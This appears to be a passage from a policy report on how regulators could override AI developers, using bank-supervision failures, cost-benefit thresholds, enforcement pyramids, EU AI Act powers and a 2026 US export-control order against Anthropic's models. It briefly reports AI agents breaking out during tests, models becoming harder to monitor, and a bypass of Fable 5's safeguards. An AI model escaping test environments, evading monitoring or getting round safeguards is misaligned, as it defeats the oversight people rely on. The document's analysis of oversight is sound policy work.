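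Even the 90-day deadline leaves some room for judgement. The regulator can take another action instead of appointing a receiver (who sells the bank or winds it up) if it documents why that action would better serve the law's purpose and the FDIC agrees. It must then reconsider every 90 days. Officials who want to wait must justify waiting, and that requirement seems more worth copying for AI than the 2% figure.

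### How Silicon Valley Bank failed with good ratios

At the end of 2022, ten weeks before Silicon Valley Bank failed, its parent company's main capital ratio was 12%, above the average for banks of its size, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. That ratio weights assets by risk, so it isn't directly comparable with the table.

Silicon Valley Bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 by taking deposits from technology companies, mostly in accounts too large for deposit insurance to cover fully, and had invested much of the money in long-term securities. The securities lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, but the capital rules let the bank leave the unrealised losses out of its capital ratio. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40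 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after that. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, only two days after the announcement, and a 90-day deadline is little use in a run that fast.

Supervisors had seen much of the trouble coming. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, counted 31 open findings against it in a review published that April, about three times as many as at similar banks. Some of the managers' conduct would have done badly on the five-question test. When the bank exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk, they changed the model's assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk. They also switched to easier assumptions after the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a run. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, and many AI executives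 would probably recognise that pattern.

Yet the supervisors didn't downgrade the bank until August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed. According to the review, one cause was a culture that valued consensus and kept accumulating evidence. Staff felt they had to meet "a higher burden of proof" than before, although no formal policy required it. An authority's standard of evidence can apparently rise without anyone deciding to raise it, which is a good reason to write the standard down.

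GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures required examiners to consider how many findings were open and how serious they were, but set no threshold for how many were too many. Officials defended this as a way to treat each bank according to its circumstances. The FDIC was just as slow with Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. In 2018, it raised concerns about the bank's ability to survive a run. Those concerns were still open when it took its first enforcement action, one day before the bank closed.

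The FDIC has since adopted a compromise between triggers and judgement. Its examiners must consider enforcement if a serious finding is still open at the end of an examination cycle, and must justify in writing any recommendation not to escalate. GAO calculates that this rule would have made examiners consider enforcement at Signature as early as 2019, though they might still have decided to wait. GAO also wants Congress to add triggers for problems such as interest-rate risk and poor management. FDIC officials reasonably objected that the factors behind past crises may not matter in the next one. GAO notes that Congress had not acted on the proposal by February 2026.

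### The dispute over process faults

Both sides of the argument that followed agree that the supervisors failed, but disagree about whether the supervisors paid too little attention to the bank's processes or far too much.

Newell (2023) took the second view in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell*. Newell, a bank lawyer and a fellow at an industry group, counted six findings about liquidity (the ability to pay depositors on demand) and one about interest-rate risk among the 31. Thirteen concerned information technology and security. He argued that even the seven relevant findings dealt mostly with how the bank measured its risks rather than how much risk it carried.

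Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, went further in October 2026, saying that none of the 54 findings since 2019 had addressed the bank's core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. The Federal Reserve's own list includes findings on the bank's stress tests and its emergency funding plan. Her claim is hard to reconcile with that list unless findings about process don't count, and the dispute is mostly about whether they should.

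Regulators have moved towards Newell's view. In April, Guynn and Williams told Federal Reserve staff in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that a safety finding requires "a significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's finances, or significant harm that has already happened. Enforcement against an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, followed with a binding rule that took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

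Under the new rule in the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), to count as unsafe, a practice must be imprudent and must either have done material financial harm or be "likely" to do so if it continues. For a lower-level finding, it is enough that such harm "could reasonably be expected". The agencies refused to turn "likely" into a percentage such as 10% or 51% because, they say, nobody can quantify the probability of future events that precisely.

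Michael Barr, who held Bowman's post when the bank failed, has opposed these changes. Barr (2025), in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, argues that weak management usually shows up in unclear responsibilities and in warnings that nobody passes upwards before it shows up as a shortage of capital or cash. The agencies answer that they could have caught Silicon Valley Bank under their lower standard, because a sharp rise in interest rates was foreseeable throughout 2022. That is probably true, but the supervisors already had plenty of findings. They lacked an enforcement order, and the new rule sets the higher standard for issuing one.

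Newell and Bowman have a point that 31 unranked findings can obscure the one that matters. An AI regulator that wrote up every missing document would have the same problem. But their remedy suits a bank much better than an AI developer. Supervisors can estimate from a bank's accounts how much a rise in interest rates would cost it. No comparable figure exists for a developer, so faults in its processes may be the only evidence available before an accident. Some commenters on the rule also objected that a "likely" standard would exclude improbable disasters. For AI this objection is close to decisive, since a 2% chance of catastrophe isn't "likely" in any ordinary sense.

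### Weighing the two possible mistakes

An authority can intervene when a developer's controls are sound, or hold back when they are broken. A simple rule compares the costs of these mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the controls are broken, *L* the loss to expect if they are broken and nobody intervenes, *s* the share of that loss that intervention would avert, and *K* the cost of intervening, including delays to useful products. The expected loss from waiting is *p* × *L*. The expected loss from acting is *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*, plus *K*. Acting is therefore better when

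*p* × *s* × *L* > *K*

or, put as a threshold, when *p* is greater than *K* ÷ (*s* × *L*). Suppose intervention costs $2 billion and would avert half the loss.

| Expected loss if the controls are broken | Probability at which acting becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 40% |
| $100 billion | 4% |
| $1,000 billion | 0.4% |

The calculation accounts for unlikely but very large losses, which the Federal Reserve's new test can miss. Guynn and Williams require both the probability and the harm to be significant, so a 2% chance of losing $500 billion could fail on probability alone, even though the expected loss is $10 billion.

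It can also help an authority decide when to stop investigating. If the authority puts *p* at 10% in the middle row, acting at once averts $5 billion on average and costs $2 billion, a net gain of $3 billion. If an investigation could establish for certain whether the controls were broken, the authority would intervene only in the one case in ten that needed it, for an average gain of $4.8 billion. Investigating first is therefore worth $1.8 billion, less any harm done in the meantime. If the avertable loss is spread evenly over a year, each month of waiting costs about $0.4 billion, so the investigation is worthwhile only if it takes less than about four months. The seven months that the Federal Reserve's staff spent on their draft would be too long. Real investigations seldom establish anything for certain, so waiting is worth even less.

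The rule is far too sensitive to the estimate of harm, *L*, to be the legal standard by itself. Informed people's estimates of the harm AI could do differ by much more than the factor of 100 between the table's first and last rows. *L* also depends on a second probability, because broken controls don't always lead to catastrophe. If they would cause a $1,000 billion catastrophe one time in ten, *L* is $100 billion, but if they would cause it one time in a hundred, *L* is $10 billion. Two officials could therefore agree about everything they had found inside a company, and about how bad a catastrophe would be, and still set thresholds of 4% and 40%.

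Whoever chooses *L* can therefore choose the verdict. At a threshold of 0.4%, an official could override almost any developer, because no company can show that its controls are 99.6% certain to work. An official who would rather not confront a powerful company can use the $10 billion figure and wait. Courts couldn't do much about either decision. The judges in the Tameside case could check the minister's claims about building contracts and school places, but a judge has no good way to decide whether the right figure is $100 billion or $1,000 billion. A developer also couldn't work out in advance what it had to fix.

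The calculation is still useful inside the authority if officials write down their figures before they decide and try the whole plausible range. If they put *p* at 50%, acting is worthwhile in all three rows. At 10%, whether acting is worthwhile depends on which row is right, so the authority should look for a less burdensome measure while it learns more.

### Four possible triggers for AI

A trigger for outside intervention in AI has to fire early enough to help, be hard for the developer to game, and stay meaningful as the technology changes. None of the obvious candidates does well on all three.

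| Trigger | How early it fires | How a developer could game it | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a set level of dangerous capability | Early, often before release | Test half-heartedly, or stop just below the line | Quickly, as models outgrow the tests |
| The developer misses a safety commitment | Fairly early, if the commitment has a date | Promise little, or withdraw the promise first | Slowly, unless the company can rewrite it |
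| Similar incidents recur | Late, since something has gone wrong at least twice | Look less hard, or classify the incidents as unrelated | Slowly |
| The developer obstructs evaluators | At any time, once evaluators have a right to be there | Delay politely, or bury them in files | Hardly at all |

Capability thresholds are triggered earliest, but they are the weakest evidence of a structural failure. A company with excellent controls may have a very dangerous model, so crossing a threshold should oblige the authority only to inspect those controls. Numerical thresholds also invite close calls just below the line, as when Anthropic estimated its research acceleration at just under a factor of 2.

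A missed commitment is better evidence about a company's governance, and anyone can check whether a company met a dated commitment, such as the White House Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor. But penalties for broken promises give companies a reason to make fewer of them. No regulator could yet have enforced Anthropic's promise to pause when the company dropped it. Missed commitments work best as a trigger for intervention when a statute sets the minimum that a company must promise.

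Repeated incidents are harder to dismiss than a single one. Suppose an authority could intervene after two related incidents within six months. At OpenAI, the crash in early July would have met that threshold, about a week before the intrusion at Hugging Face peaked, if the company had been required to report both the crash and May's warning. California's law didn't require it to report both, so the authority would also have needed a broader definition of an incident.

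Obstruction is probably the most telling of the four, since a company whose controls work usually has less to hide. But companies also have legitimate secrets, so the trigger should apply only where evaluators have a legal right to what they request. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report wouldn't qualify, because METR had agreed to them. Officials can abuse this trigger too, by demanding so much that any company would fall behind.

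Given these weaknesses, a trigger should force a decision without dictating it. When one fires, a named official might have 30 days to act or give written reasons for not acting, much as the FDIC's examiners now do. A company could still game one trigger, but it would struggle to keep its test scores low, its promises intact and its incident log clean while letting evaluators see everything.

It matters that the official who decides is named. Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, attributed some of the delay at Silicon Valley Bank to confusion over who could decide. She has announced that the Federal Reserve will reorganise its supervision from twelve districts into five regions, each under one accountable leader, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

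### How much proof each measure needs

How much evidence is enough depends on the action it is meant to justify. Removing a developer's directors may change the company for good, so it requires stronger evidence than a demand for documents, which takes some lawyers' time. In the middle row of the earlier table, if two measures would each avert half the loss, one that cost $0.2 billion would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.4%, and one that cost $20 billion only at 40%.

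American banking law already varies its requirements in this way. A regulator can order a bank not to begin an unsafe practice if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the bank is about to do so. To impose the heavier fines, it must show that the bank acted recklessly or knowingly. A comparable scale for AI might look like this.

| Measure | Can the authority undo it? | Proof that the controls are defective |
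|---|---|---|
| Order to preserve records or answer questions | Almost entirely | A specific reason to ask |
| Short delay to one release | Mostly | Reasonable grounds, meaning facts that would make a sensible person suspect a defect |
| Order to rebuild a control | Partly | More likely than not |
| Removal of directors | Hardly | Clear and convincing evidence, well above "more likely than not" |

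The EU AI Act's standard of a "serious and substantiated concern" seems closest to the second row.

The lower rows deliberately require far more certainty than the error-cost rule does, because officials estimate *p* themselves and may be biased or wrong. As a result, the law will sometimes block an override whose expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. Reversible measures that impose little burden partly make up for this by reducing the danger while the authority collects better proof. The imminent-danger ground covers some of the remaining cases.

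These standards should apply to facts about the company's controls, such as whether a committee could block a release or when a manager changed a threshold. Documents and witnesses can settle most of these facts. The authority should also have to show how the defect could credibly lead to grave harm, but it shouldn't have to prove that the harm is likely. The new banking rule's main test is the likelihood of future harm, which is the hardest part for officials to prove.

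Some of a developer's decisions are irreversible. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back, but if an authority delays publication and turns out to be wrong, the company can still publish a month later. That favours requiring less evidence for a short delay. But a delay becomes harder to reverse as it continues, because customers sign with competitors and engineers leave. The authority should therefore need stronger evidence each time it renews the order. A developer that destroys records or blocks a lawful inspection shouldn't benefit from the resulting gap in the evidence, and a court could reasonably infer that the missing material was unfavourable to the developer.

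On this scale, the public evidence about OpenAI would support only some measures in December 2026. An order to rebuild the company's controls would probably fail, because the structural failure has been proven only for July. The authority does have reasonable grounds to demand the incident logs and to test whether staff can now stop a run quickly. If OpenAI failed the test or unlawfully refused it, the case for ordering repairs would be much stronger.

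## Choosing a measure, from dialogue to withdrawal of a model

An authority with enough evidence to act can usually choose among several measures, and the harshest is often the wrong one. If a developer's committee can't block releases, banning a model won't give it that power. A developer that has overlooked a gap in its tests may close it after one phone call. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the best-known advice on how to choose. The European Union's AI Act now gives officials powers they could use in much the way the book recommends.

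### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote for regulators who disagreed about whether to persuade companies or punish them. They thought an agency relying on either alone would do badly, since some companies exploit a soft regulator and others stop cooperating with a harsh one. They proposed *tit-for-tat*, a strategy from game theory. The agency cooperates first, gets tougher if the company defies it, and relents once the company complies.

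The agency arranges its measures as a pyramid, with the cheap, mild ones it uses all the time at the base and the severe ones it hardly ever uses at the top. Gezelius (2019) explains in *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* that inspectors start at the bottom and then match the company's response.

Severe measures serve mainly to make developers comply with mild ones. Suppose repairing a faulty control would cost a developer €50 million, and losing the right to sell its model would cost €1 billion. If the developer sees a 10% chance that refusing will end in a ban, refusal has an expected cost of €100 million, so it makes the repair. At 3%, the expected cost is only €30 million, so it refuses. The threat therefore has to be believable as well as large. If a regulator can only impose bans, its threats are not very believable, because nobody expects it to remove a major product over a late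 document. Intermediate measures help because each one the regulator takes makes the next more plausible.

Ayres and Braithwaite expected agencies with tougher sanctions to need them less often. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), Braithwaite later argued that this does not always hold where the top sanction is violence.

One of the pyramid's middle steps is *enforced self-regulation*. A company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and the agency enforces them if the company doesn't. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) had already proposed that each company also have an internal compliance group to watch for violations and recommend discipline. This arrangement suits AI developers because they understand their models better than officials do and the models change faster than statutes.

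California's SB 53 goes about halfway, because the state can enforce a developer's own safety framework but no official has to approve the text.

### Evidence from chemical plants and factories

The theory predicts that companies regulate themselves better when somebody outside can punish them. The American chemical industry provided a test of self-regulation without such punishment. In 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that members had to accept. The programme had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored them.

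*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied nearly 3,000 plants over the period 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

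But the same two economists found that Responsible Care cut accidents by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If that is right, voluntary codes work best against harms that the company would suffer. An AI developer has good commercial reasons to prevent the theft of its model, and weaker ones to prevent its model from attacking someone else's computers.

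Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked more directly at outside pressure by following American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal programme that offered lower penalties to companies that found and disclosed their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

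The finding on threats fits poorly with a simple version of the pyramid. Threatened companies may promise whatever will make the regulator go away. Or regulators may have threatened the companies least willing to change, in which case the threats did less damage than the figures suggest. Either way, the study supports frequent inspection much more clearly than it supports threatening letters. Ayres and Braithwaite would probably not object, since they wanted agencies to use a mild tone while everyone knew what powers the agencies had.

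A broader systematic review from 2016, on how to deter corporate crime, similarly found that combinations of measures worked more reliably than single ones. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* lists it among the evidence for the theory.

### The EU's sequence of powers

The AI Act comes closer to a full pyramid than any other AI law. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for the most advanced ones, which may pose *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm such as a biological attack or loss of control. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The table follows the wording of the Act's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, except for the first row, which describes a practice that has no article of its own.

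| Step | What triggers it | What the Commission can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Informal compliance dialogue | Nothing specified | Explanations and voluntary changes |
| Information demand (Article 91) | Nothing specified for documents the Act already requires; other information must be necessary to assess compliance | Documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code |
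| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | Nothing specified; the AI Office may hold one before any formal request | Further information, or an offer of commitments |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The developer of a systemic-risk model offers safeguards during a structured dialogue | Promises with legal force |
| Order to comply (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Compliance with Articles 53 and 54, mainly on documentation, copyright and EU representatives |
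| Mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | Safeguards for the model |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Limits on the model's sale in the EU, or its removal |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or a failure to provide information, access or a requested measure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

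Restriction and withdrawal are the clearest overrides because they replace the developer's decision to sell the model. Oddly, the test for them is looser than the test for mitigation. The Commission must evaluate a model and find a serious concern before it can demand safeguards, but it can have the model withdrawn whenever it considers that necessary and appropriate. EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably reject a withdrawal ordered because of missing paperwork. But a developer can't tell from Article 93 what conduct would get its model barred from the EU market, so the threat gives it less reason to behave well.

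The order to comply doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks those duties, but it can order safeguards only after completing an evaluation or securing a commitment.

The European Commission has impressive power to evaluate models. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to a model's weights, the computers that run it and everything employees can see. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. METR had to accept redactions at Anthropic, but a developer that blocks an official evaluation risks a fine. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous year. This protects independence but may count against some of the people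 who know these models best.

However, an evaluation examines a model, and a structural failure may instead lie in who can stop a release. The structured dialogue is better suited to examining that kind of failure, because under Article 92 it can cover internal testing and other internal procedures.

Binding commitments are probably the best part of the sequence and the closest to enforced self-regulation. The developer designs the remedy, and the Commission makes it binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. The Commission can reopen a fining case it has closed if the developer ignores its commitments or they don't work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares these commitments to those in EU competition cases, where companies can offer to change their conduct without an official finding that they broke the law. It also warns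 that developers will notice if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances.

### A fine for a company with €30 billion in turnover

Article 101 sets a single ceiling on fines for developers of general-purpose models, which applies both to withholding information and to breaching the safety duties. Commentators disagree about the size of the fines. Christoph describes a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, while The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a range that reaches 7% or €35 million.

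For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion in the preceding financial year, the maximum fine is 3% of that turnover, or €900 million. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The €900 million maximum is far above the penalties in California or New York, but it is only about eleven days' turnover.

The actual fine would usually be lower. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the developer has made. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

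Whether a maximum fine of €900 million is enough depends on how much the developer gains by disobeying. Suppose it makes €150 million a month in profit from a model that the Commission has asked it to withdraw. If the case takes a year, the developer makes €1.8 billion and keeps €900 million after paying the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which could remove this gain by growing for as long as the developer refuses, but it sets no rate for them.

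Fast growth also helps the developer. If its turnover was €10 billion in the preceding year and has since reached €30 billion, the ceiling is still €300 million.

### What the AI Office has done since August

Developers had to comply with the Act for most new models from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. (Models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor.) During that year the AI Office relied on informal dialogue, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* still calls a "first tool of choice".

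Dialogue produced uneven results. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to any discussion of access. A Commission spokesman, quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, then said that it would make sure to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, if needed, once the Commission's powers began in August. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. The timing fits the idea that a coming sanction strengthens dialogue, although Anthropic may have had other reasons.

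The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal information demands on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which is probably wrong because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on them on 26 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the demands.

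Some demands concerned safety and security. Others, according to Mondaq, went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogue. Because those companies had ignored dialogue, the mildest step, the AI Office moved them to the next one, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would advise.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed to the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received demands (*KI-Angriffe*). In follow-up questions, the Commission asked how many incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had had, where the EU was affected, and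 what the two companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or possibly January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Requesting information is therefore the only formal power the AI Office has publicly used against the two developers so far.

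The proceedings may also run into a legal problem, because the Act exempts research and the break-outs happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have doubted whether the Act reaches that far, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If those experts are right, none of the EU's powers in this sequence could apply to the worst structural failure that outsiders have found so far.

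Before enforcement began, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Forty people can run a few serious investigations, since METR's study of Anthropic took fewer than three full-time staff. But the unit must also read replies from dozens of companies, and a developer that knows officials are busy has less reason to fear a stronger measure.

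### When one failure is too many

Tit-for-tat depends on repeated interaction. The regulator sees how the company responds to a mild measure and adjusts, so a mistake at the bottom of the pyramid causes a short delay and some harm. If the first failure could be catastrophic, the regulator may not get a chance to adjust. For this reason, Baldwin and Black (2008) argue in *Really responsive regulation* that regulators who control potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the higher levels.

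Escalating one step at a time can be slow, as it has been in the EU. On 6 December, 104 days after its first demands for information, the Commission was still reading answers about break-outs that had happened in the summer. Suppose a developer announces that it will publish a dangerous model's weights in ten weeks, and each of the regulator's four steps takes six weeks. The weights will have been public for eight weeks when the regulator begins the fourth step, which is too late for a recall to work.

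Defenders of the pyramid can fairly reply that its order is a presumption, and that a regulator can start higher up when the danger requires it. The AI Act permits this. The AI Office can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first demanding documents, structured dialogue is always optional, and the wording on withdrawal doesn't require an earlier evaluation. The Commission can also block a model urgently before opening proceedings, but it would need preliminary evidence that the developer had broken the Act. It might therefore be unable to use this power against a dangerous decision by a law-abiding company.

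A regulator can also combine measures. For example, it can ask a developer to delay a release for three weeks and use that time for an evaluation and a structured dialogue.

Starting with one of the most severe measures can discourage companies from reporting incidents, as heavy fines can. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer's incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express. The risk of discouraging such reports is worth taking when a delay could allow irreversible harm, but not when a training-data summary is late.

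So the objection rules out using the pyramid as a fixed routine, but most of the pyramid is still sound. A regulator should choose its first step mainly by what could happen before the next one takes effect. The company's attitude, which matters so much in tit-for-tat, should come second.

### Matching the measure to the defect

Even a strong measure fails if it does not address the defect. The table lists a proposed first measure for each kind of finding, assuming the authority has the necessary legal powers. The EU has only some of these powers.

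| What the authority has found | First measure | If the developer refuses or fails |
|---|---|---|
| No control for a grave risk | Binding commitment to build one by a set date, with the risky activity on hold until then | Ordered safeguards, then restriction of the model |
| The people running the control can't stop the business | Binding commitment to give them power to halt a release or training run | A forced change to the company's governance |
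| Managers bypassed the control | Demand for the full record, and outside review of the next similar decision | A fine, larger if managers hid what they did |
| Known faults stay open | Dated list of repairs, which outside testers check | Restriction of the models that the faults affect |
| The developer withholds evidence | Evaluation with the same access as employees | A fine for each refusal, and restriction if the danger is grave |
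| Competition leads every developer to weaken the same safeguard | One rule for all of them | Penalties under that rule |
| A reasonable decision that the authority dislikes | Dialogue and published reasons | A request to the legislature for a new law |

The measure has to apply where the defect is. OpenAI's failure in July happened in its test environments, so withdrawing its products from the EU would have punished the company and inconvenienced its customers without making the next test safer. A binding commitment to run monitoring during every cybersecurity evaluation would have addressed the problem. Withdrawal makes more sense when the danger comes from customers using the model, as it did when people used Grok to edit photographs of real women.

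Disobeying an order should also cost a developer more than complying with it. Officials can estimate what the developer would earn by ignoring the order and compare that with the largest fine they could realistically collect. If the fine is smaller, they should restrict the model or, where the law allows, ask a court to enforce the order, rather than spend a year pursuing the fine while the danger continues.

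The developer's record should affect how much the authority relies on its promises. Short and Toffel's results suggest that companies with a history of poor compliance are poorly suited to self-policing. If a developer has broken one commitment, the authority should therefore issue a direct order or appoint a monitor the second time, even if the developer's new promises sound sincere.

The authority should publish its usual sequence of measures and the time it allows for each, so that companies know what will happen if they refuse. Although there is evidence against explicit threats, a schedule that applies to every developer is less like a threat than a warning letter sent to one. It also lets officials focus their first conversation with a company on the fault itself. Nobody has tested whether AI developers would respond differently to a schedule than to an explicit threat. An authority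 that tries this should record which promises it obtained under threat and check a year later whether companies kept them.

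## Acting in an emergency

Choosing a measure that fits a defect takes time, but officials sometimes believe they have only hours. The US government believed this on 12 June 2026, when it used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before openly intervened to limit the release of a frontier model. The government also had no rules for such an order and had to settle the terms as it went along.

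### Eighteen days in June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

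What followed did not strictly contradict that disclaimer, because the disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, nevertheless calls what followed a stark contradiction. A developer that read the order on 2 June still had little reason to expect to need the government's permission by the end of the following week.

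Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to everyone, with extra safeguards to block the dangerous abilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

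Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

The two sides describe the next day differently. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. telling it to take both models down within 90 minutes, with no detail beyond a "national security threat". *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that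 Amodei had three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow and the safeguards were sound. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an *is-informed letter* from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

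The order formally concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, by about 10 p.m. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this outcome and used export law because it was available.

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the controls on Fable 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

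Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests.

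### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export law mostly controls things that leave the country, but Fable 5 stays in the country while people abroad use it. It runs on servers, which receive users' questions and send back answers.

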